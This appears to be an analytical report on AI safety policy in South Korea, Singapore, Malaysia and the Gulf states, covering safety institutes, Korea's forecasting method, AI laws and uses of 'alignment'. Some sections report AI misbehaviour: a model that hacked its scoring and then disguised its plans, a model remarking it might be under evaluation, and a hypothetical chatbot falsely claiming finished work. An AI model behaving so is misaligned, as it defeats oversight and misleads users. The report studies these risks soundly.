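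These ratios exaggerate the neglect, because a safety test costs far less than a data centre. The small number of evaluators is more worrying, since six people cannot examine every important model that companies release in a year. In December 2025 the ministry published a safety evaluation of a language model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute had carried out with a national standards body. Kakao's model did at least as well as similar models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

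The institute gained two foreign partners in June 2026. It agreed with OpenAI to develop safety tests that reflect the Korean language and society, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI already had such agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. A day later the ministry announced its agreement with Anthropic. 김 (2026), in *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*, reports that the two sides will evaluate models in Korean, try to make AI agents misbehave, and share information about cyber threats. But the American order against Anthropic's two strongest models was still in force, so the Korean evaluators could not have tested them that day.

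### Singapore: a university centre

In May 2024 the Singapore government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. It had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. The institute works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and develops most of the country's AI testing tools. A university can recruit researchers more easily than a ministry, but it has no authority over companies, so the institute needs IMDA's contacts.

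Much of Singapore's testing concerns languages and cultures that American developers know less well. In late 2024 IMDA ran a challenge in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get culturally biased answers out of four language models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has since published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026).

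IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). The two will exchange methods for testing frontier models (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). In October, Anthropic opened a Singapore office and signed an agreement with the digital ministry. The company pledged technical exchanges on evaluating its models (Koh, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, 2026). These exchanges will include Singapore's safety institutions and cover testing standards and incident response, according to Telecompaper.

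The published terms of the Korean and Singaporean agreements do not promise access to models before release. Evaluators who start on release day can still find faults, but millions of people may already be using the model by the time they do.

### The international network and the states outside it

Both institutes belong to an international network that began work in November 2024. Its other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. In October 2025 Kim Myung-joo said that institutes were moving from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025,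 *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

The network's most practical work is joint testing. In one exercise, institutes sent two open-weight models the same kinds of harmful requests in ten languages, including Korean and Malay, and compared how well the safeguards held. They later tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Small institutes benefit because they can contribute one language or one type of task and receive everyone's results.

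Neither Malaysia nor any Gulf state belongs to the network. The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI safety summit in 2023. In the UAE, companies and research centres have since done more than the government. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute joined other AI developers in Seoul in 2024 in committing to publish plans for managing severe risks. G42 and Korea AISI were also represented in the discussions behind Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities. Malaysia worked through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose member states agreed to create their own AI safety network while Malaysia was chair in 2025.

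### How Korea's institute looks ahead

Korea AISI is the only one of these bodies that regularly publishes foresight on AI risk. It calls the work forecasting, but the method combines horizon scanning with scenario planning, and the reports give no probabilities.

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Forecasting Methodology* (2025) sets out the steps. Each week, research firms and experts with doctorates choose 8 to 10 issues from the news, spread as evenly as possible across policy, industry, technology and other subjects. The experts give each issue five keywords and standardise them, for instance by changing "evaluate" to "evaluation". They then link each keyword to the other four, which makes ten links per issue. Every three months they join all the links into one network and use three measures to find the most important keywords:

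- Weighted-degree centrality adds up a keyword's links.
- Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to keywords that are themselves well connected.
- Betweenness centrality measures how often a keyword lies on the shortest route between two others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a very quiet quarter produced only three issues:

1. The United States restricts an Anthropic model (US, Anthropic, export control, model, security).
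2. The British institute tests an AI agent (UK, agent, security, AISI, test).
3. Korea and Canada agree to test models together (Korea, Canada, agreement, AISI, test).

| Keywords | Weighted degree | Eigenvector | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 8 | 0.78 | 28 |
| AISI, test (each) | 8 | 1.00 | 10.5 |
| UK, agent (each) | 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Korea, Canada, agreement (each) | 4 | 0.55 | 0 |
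| US, Anthropic, export control, model (each) | 4 | 0.30 | 0 |

Security, AISI and test each appear in two issues, so they tie on weighted degree with eight links each. AISI and test have the highest eigenvector centrality because they appear together twice, which raises both their scores. Security has the highest betweenness because it is the only keyword connecting the American restriction to the rest of the news. All 28 paths between the four keywords found only in that issue and the seven on the other side run through security.

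The experts treat keywords with many links as immediate influences, those with high eigenvector scores as medium-term ones, and those with high betweenness as connections between separate debates. They group the leading keywords into policy, industry and geopolitics, discuss how each group might develop, and then write a scenario for it. They also consider lower-ranked keywords so that they don't miss an emerging issue.

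Each issue gives a keyword four links, so a keyword's weighted degree is about four times the number of articles in which it appears. In the first forecast, *AI Safety Forecast Report* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives "risk", "UK" and "AISI" a weighted degree of 68 each, which implies that each appears in about 17 of the 98 articles. It is unsurprising that "risk" is a top keyword in a collection of articles about AI safety.

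If each of the second forecast's 125 articles had produced ten links, its network would have had 1,250, but Jang and colleagues report 849 without explaining the difference. They may have merged repeated links or left out some articles, and either choice could change the rankings.

### What the forecasts expected and what happened

The institute published five forecasts between August 2025 and September 2026.

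| Published | News covered | Leading keyword | Scenario about security or rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | May to July 2025 | Risk | Yes |
| November 2025 | August to October 2025 | United States | Yes |
| February 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 | Regulation | Yes |
| May 2026 | February to April 2026 | Governance | None listed |
| September 2026 | May to July 2026 | AISI | Yes |

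The first three forecasts described similar futures. Governments might agree on laws and standards, leading companies might set the standards themselves, or rivalry between the United States and China might make safety a matter of national security. In the August 2025 security scenario, Jang and colleagues wrote that even allies might quarrel over the movement of AI services across borders. By November, they expected the two powers to build safety certification into export controls.

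Part of the forecast came true in June 2026, when an American order cut off allies too. The forecast was right about the kind of event but wrong about the mechanism, since the order did not depend on a dispute over certificates. The Trump administration had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release. It later reversed that request, according to a Telegraph account summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

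The industry scenario also has some support. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a body to set their own safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). Evidence for the stronger-law scenario was mixed. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed delaying some of its AI rules.

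In May 2026, a month before the American order, Korea AISI announced three scenarios about evaluating models, managing the behaviour of AI agents and sharing responsibility among institutions, none of which was about rivalry between states. The September edition, which covered the months when the order was in the news, brought the subject back and named export controls as a key factor. Any method that chooses its driving factors from the last three months of news has this weakness. The November forecast would have prepared officials better for the order in June.

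The institute justifies using networks by arguing that a whole system changes more slowly than its parts, but its own results give this limited support. "AISI" ranked second for eigenvector centrality in August 2025, was outside the top twenty in November, and ranked first on all three measures in September 2026.

The forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) describes three futures without ranking them, and in later editions the institute adds that its scenarios can happen together. Under the published method, experts are supposed to select the most likely scenario. If they did so in each edition, outsiders could check the institute's record, much as KISTEP checked Korea's early Delphi surveys.

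Korea AISI acknowledges that its data may be late or incomplete and that its experts may share the same biases. It analyses only developments abroad and gives priority to other safety institutes, which helps explain why "AISI" scores so highly. In September it warned that the rankings reflect its own choice of news. Excluding Korea is a more serious limit, because a scan of foreign developments will miss a failure in a Korean bank's AI system. A separate project, a map of AI risks arranged by cause, stage and the people involved, could fill part of this gap. The institute discussed the map with IST, an American think tank, in 2025.

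### Korea's law and the largest models

Korea's parliament passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product or service uses generative AI and label realistic fakes. They have further duties when they provide AI for sensitive uses, such as medical devices, hiring and loans.

Article 32 applies to AI systems that were trained using at least 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), use the most advanced technology and pose wide-ranging risks. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister.

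If each advanced chip performs a thousand trillion (10^15) useful calculations a second, 1,000 chips would need about three years to reach that threshold. The 15,000 chips planned for Korea's national computing centre by 2028 would need about eleven weeks, and the 400,000 at the Abilene campus in Texas about three days. The strictest part of the Korean law therefore applies mainly to foreign companies for now.

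South Korea's AI law would be difficult to enforce against large foreign providers. They must appoint a representative in Korea, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A company that fails to assess risks can be fined only if it refuses the minister's order to correct the problem. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the possible loss of Korean customers matters far more than the fine.

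A compute threshold also misses some dangerous systems. A developer can use distillation to give a smaller model some of a larger one's abilities and stay far below the limit. The rule is still useful because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computing it will use.

### Voluntary rules in the other states

| State | Safety institute | General AI law | Main guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
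| South Korea | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | Rules under the law |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| Malaysia | No | In preparation | Voluntary guidelines and code of ethics |
| UAE | No | No | Charter of AI principles (2024) |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Ethics principles (2023) and generative AI guidelines (2024) |
| Qatar | No | No | Guidelines, with binding rules for financial firms |

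Singapore has chosen testing over general AI legislation. Its regulators published a framework for companies in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. In 2022, IMDA released AI Verify, testing software that *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) describes as a practical way for organisations to check their AI systems against governance principles. A bank could use it to measure whether a loan model treats groups of customers differently, then answer questions about who supervises the model. The software produces a report but does not decide whether the system is good enough to use.

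This approach lets officials revise their guidance as AI changes, without waiting for parliament. It works best with companies that want to show customers they are careful. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to run the test. Singapore does legislate on narrower problems. In 2024, for example, its parliament banned realistic fakes of election candidates during campaigns.

Malaysia has moved more slowly towards a law. Ahmad calls the 2024 guidelines a foundation for rules in particular industries and refers only to "potential AI legislation". The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, later said the government aimed to finish an AI governance bill by mid-2026. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Malaysia* lists a voluntary code of ethics, a primer for company boards and a service that helps firms adopt international standards, all from 2026, but no law.

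The Gulf governments rely mostly on guidelines, which suit their effort to attract foreign AI companies. Qatar's central bank, however, requires the firms it licenses to follow its AI rules. Gulf rulers can also control AI without a general law, since the state owns or directs many of the companies that build and buy it. But a state-owned company's safety checks are a poor substitute for an independent institute, particularly where the company's chairman is also a senior official, as at G42.

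### Can a small institute influence foreign developers?

In September 2025 OpenAI credited the American and British safety institutes with finding security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which it then fixed. The evaluators had good access and could show the company specific flaws. There appears to be no public example of an American developer changing a model because of a Korean or Singaporean test.

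The agreements of 2026 are weaker evidence, since a company gives up little by signing one. Anthropic announced its agreements in Seoul and Singapore within a day of opening an office in each city, so it may have wanted good relations with new customers and regulators as much as help with safety. An agreement would be stronger evidence if the company promised access by a fixed date, or published the institute's findings when it released a model.

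Korea AISI's small staff is only part of its problem. Britain's institute has 200 evaluators, yet the Trump administration could still ask American companies to withhold new models from it. Korea AISI would be in the same position even with thirty times its staff. It can test open-weight models without permission, but to test an unreleased American model it needs the company's consent and, in practice, Washington's.

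Small institutes can best influence AI developers where they know something the developers do not. A Korean evaluator can write a request in slang or regional dialect that gets past safeguards built mainly in English, and the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault because it wants Korean customers. Korea AISI and its Singaporean counterpart can also share methods for finding such faults with the British institute, which often sees models before release. This would give them some influence over unreleased models that they cannot access themselves, as long as the US government continues to let the British institute see those models.

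## What alignment means in these states' policies

Officials and researchers use "alignment" to mean three things when they discuss AI. Technical alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Cultural alignment means making a model reflect a nation's language and values. Geopolitical alignment means siding with the United States or China.

A system can be aligned in one sense but not in another. Suppose a Gulf ministry runs a chatbot on American chips and trains it to speak good Arabic and respect local custom. The chatbot may still tell people that it has submitted their forms when it has not, which is a failure of technical alignment.

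### The wording each state uses

| State | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | "distributed AI alignment" (state software institute, 2025) | Technical, though undefined |
| Singapore | research "in alignment with our national AI agenda" (officials, 2025) | In line with a plan |
| UAE | promise to "further align their national security regulations with the United States" (White House account, 2025) | Geopolitical |
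| Malaysia | promise to "align with all unilateral export controls" of the United States (trade agreement, 2025) | Geopolitical |
| Saudi Arabia | AI based on "fundamental human rights and cultural values" (ethics principles, 2023) | Cultural, without the word |
| Qatar | ethics "rooted in local context" (national strategy, 2019) | Cultural, without the word |

Governments have the strongest incentive to keep their geopolitical promises, because Washington can withhold chips from those that break them. They face no comparable penalty for neglecting technical alignment. The head of the Emirati company G42 explained its break with Chinese suppliers to the Financial Times in 2023 by saying, "We cannot work with both sides."

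Singapore's officials mostly use "alignment" to talk about plans and rules. The phrase in the table comes from ETHOS's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), where two officials describe a scheme for visiting professors. The closest technical priority they name is "Responsible AI", which covers attacks on models and the difficulty of seeing how models reach decisions. This overlaps with technical alignment, but a model can resist attack and have decisions that are easy to trace while still pursuing the wrong goal. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore also wants to align South-East Asian approaches to governing AI when it chairs ASEAN. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary published by the OECD, uses "alignment" in the same way, to mean similar rules that would let AI spread more easily across the region.

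Singapore has tried to avoid choosing between the United States and China. When China invited it to join a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the government said it would weigh the invitation alongside its other international engagements (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). Later that month the foreign minister called at the United Nations for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). A framework that included both countries would suit Singapore because it trades heavily with each.

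SK Telecom's reported loss of access in June 2026 suggests that an ally's companies still have to satisfy the US government individually, even though South Korea is a US treaty ally.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists rather than ministers wrote the fullest account of technical alignment from any of these states. On 26 April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean safety institutes. They took part as individuals and did not discuss AI policy.

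Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted the research problems into three groups. An AI agent that pays a hospital's suppliers shows what each involves:

- **Risk assessment:** testing whether the agent would pay a forged invoice, and estimating the harm if it did.
- **Development:** defining a valid payment, training the agent to follow the definition and checking that it does.
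- **Control:** watching payments once the agent is in use, stopping it if necessary and preparing the hospital to recover from mistakes.

Much of the work on alignment falls under development. Song and colleagues observe that scientists do not know what goals, if any, current AI systems have, so in practice researchers settle for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They can measure behaviour, but a model could behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

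Song and colleagues name reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as one of the main problems for researchers to work on. One model found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and passed tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Song and colleagues want researchers to search specifications for loopholes and find better ways to specify goals, including systems that remain uncertain about what a user wants and learn it as they go.

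Alignment is also difficult because one person's preferences change and sometimes conflict, and different people want different things. Song and colleagues call disagreement between people "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest borrowing accepted procedures such as voting. Technical alignment depends on cultural alignment here, because somebody has to decide whose intentions count before an engineer can make a model follow them.

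They also recommend horizon scanning, scenario analysis and the Delphi method for judging AI risks that have not yet appeared, and note that few people in the field use these techniques. Singapore and South Korea have used them for about three decades and could share that experience. Korea's safety institute has made a start with its quarterly forecasts.

### What followed the Consensus

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth group of problems, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The weakness in the working definition had also become a practical difficulty within a year. The paper reports that the testing company Apollo Research could not treat its tests of Anthropic's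 Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be under evaluation.

The new edition has a section on "pluralistic and legal alignment", meaning ways to balance different people's views and keep AI systems within the law. Bengio and colleagues warn of "pluralism washing", in which developers adopt such methods while ignoring deeper problems of bias and unequal power. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt an agent. The list of contributors includes no Malaysian, Saudi or Qatari institution.

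Neither edition came with a budget. The closest thing to funding is Singapore's National AI Research and Development Plan of January 2026. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* puts it at more than S$1 billion for public research from 2025 to 2030, divided between fundamental research, applied research and talent. MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) lists responsible AI as one of four example priorities for new centres of fundamental research, so alignment will probably get only part of the fundamental research money. Britain opened a £15 million fund explicitly for alignment research in July 2025. None of the six governments appears to have done the same.

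### Alignment work in Korean, Singaporean and Emirati universities

Universities in these states have done more alignment research than their governments' documents suggest. In 2025 researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul published SafePath, a safety method for models that reason step by step before answering. It trains a model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" when it receives a harmful request, and does not train the rest of the reasoning. On an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, SafePath cut harmful answers by up to 90 per cent and blocked about 83 per cent of attempts to get round the safeguards. It used roughly 1/300 of the computing needed to train the model to refuse directly.

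A team led from the National University of Singapore took a different approach the same year with GuardReasoner, a separate model that checks requests and answers for harm. The team trained it on 127,000 examples with written reasoning, so that it learned to explain its verdicts. Across 13 tests, it scored about 21 points higher than Meta's guard model of the same size on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms.

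Both methods deal with harmful requests from users, which is the easier part of alignment. A model that had learned to disguise its plans could write "Let's think about safety first" and still follow them, and a guard that looks for dangerous content may miss a false report that a job is finished.

Researchers at Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, tested how safely models behave in Arabic. They wrote 5,799 questions suited to the Arab world, some openly harmful, some covertly harmful, and some harmless but containing sensitive words. They judged the answers of five models twice, once from a government's point of view and once from an opposition's. The models differed widely in safety. An answer about a protest can be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other, so a state that tunes a model to "national values" has to pick one standard or find a way to respect both.

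### Testing a model against a nation's values

South Korean researchers, including a team at KAIST, published KorNAT in 2024 to measure what they called "national alignment". KorNAT has 6,000 questions on common knowledge, drawn from Korean school materials, and 4,000 on social values. For the questions on values, the researchers surveyed 6,174 Koreans, and a model's score on each question is the share of respondents who gave the same answer. If half the respondents agree with a statement and 30 per cent disagree, a model that agrees scores 0.5 and one that disagrees scores 0.3.

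Only a few of the seven models tested reached the reference score the researchers had set. Developers have since replaced all seven, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. The score is a flawed training target, though, because a model that maximized it would always give the majority's answer and never express minority views, even those held by nearly half the country. The survey would also need repeating as opinion changes.

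AI Singapore ran a similar test for the Philippines with 150 handwritten questions about what an ordinary Filipino would say or do. Filipinos got 89 per cent right and the best model got 46 per cent. The gap supports local testing, since a model can write fluent Filipino and still misjudge a family dispute.

Besides testing a model, developers can tune it to suit local culture. For AceGPT, a 2023 Arabic model, researchers at Saudi Arabia's KAUST and a Chinese university trained a second model to score answers by how well they suited local culture, then rewarded AceGPT for high scores. Developers use the same technique for technical alignment. The scores were based on AI feedback, not a survey of Arabs, so the result depends on how well another AI model understood Arab culture. The Korean survey is slower and more expensive, but a government needs something like it to claim that a model reflects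 its people's values.

### A weak signal in Korea

In its Delphi study of December 2025, the Korean software policy institute SPRi chose 30 "future signals" from 100 candidates (SPRi, 2025). Sixteen were new that year, including "distributed AI alignment". The experts classed it as a weak signal, as they did the quantum internet and quantum sensing.

The institute's previous edition, *SPRi 디지털 미래기술 전망 2025* (박 and 강, 2025), defines a weak signal as an early-stage technology that has potential but few papers or little concentrated research. An important subject can therefore be rated weak because little research on it exists.

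The rating also doesn't include a date. 박 and 강 estimate separately whether each technology will arrive by 2027, 2031 or 2037, and both judgements can be far off. In their 2025 list, they classed AI-assisted software development as a weak signal for 2037, although they wrote elsewhere in the same report that it was rapidly entering practical use. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Another technology, which lets computers recognise what people are doing, had moved from weak signal to established trend in a single year.

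"Distributed AI alignment" is not a standard term, and could mean keeping many interacting agents in line with what people want or letting many communities decide how a model should behave. Alignment in general had a large literature by 2025, so the rating probably applies only to this narrower idea. The candidates came from other bodies' reports, so the panel may also have recognised the subject without having proposed it.

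This is slight evidence of official attention. The science ministry's fund paid for the 2025 edition, but the edition states that its views may differ from the ministry's, and it surveyed only 21 experts. It also advises Korea to find weak signals and invest in them early. If the ministry had applied that advice to alignment, the money would probably have come from its small budget for AI safety and trust.

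### Whether a middle power should pay for alignment research

The first argument for funding alignment research is that it costs relatively little. Britain's initial £15 million was less than a hundredth of what Korea's draft 2027 budget set aside for one chip purchase, and the Yonsei team worked on a model small enough for a university to run. A national model becomes outdated within months, while a good method for catching reward hacking could help everyone who uses AI, including hospitals and banks that rely on foreign models.

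Companies and governments also have reasons to share such results. Song and colleagues compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information because any accident frightens both companies' customers. Bengio and colleagues add that doubts about safety are holding back the use of AI, so a government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy also has a reason to reduce those doubts.

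The most serious objection is that middle powers have little access to frontier models. Koh reports that Singapore's agreement with Anthropic covers technical exchanges, capability building and responsible adoption. But researchers often need a model's parameters to find out why it misbehaves, and American companies keep these secret. Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute because some of the most worrying behaviour, such as recognising that they are being tested, may appear first in the strongest models.

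This limits what middle powers can study, but they can still do a good deal. Song and colleagues call for more work on "model organisms", models in which researchers plant a fault to see whether safety methods find it. A Korean or Singaporean laboratory can do this with an open-weight model, without anyone's permission. There is also plenty to study in regional languages. Singapore AISI reports that participants from 14 countries in Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge tested AI products for data leaks and found inadequate protection across languages.

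The other objection is that results are public, so a state could let others pay for the research and use what they publish. But a state may gain enough by itself to justify the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI failure would cost Singapore $50 billion and a $20 million programme lowers the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. Singapore's expected saving is $50 million, so the programme is worth funding even if every other country benefits for free. The calculation fails if an American laboratory would have done the same work anyway. A middle power should therefore avoid repeating what Anthropic or OpenAI already funds and choose problems they have less reason to solve, such as how a model should treat political disagreement in Arabic.

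Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers had too little incentive to use them. Tougher rules might therefore do more good than new research. But a middle power has limited means of enforcing rules on foreign developers, as South Korea's small maximum fine shows, whereas it can decide on its own to fund a laboratory. If their American chip licences allow it, the Gulf states could also reserve a small part of their new data centres for safety experiments, contributing computing power that university researchers elsewhere often lack.
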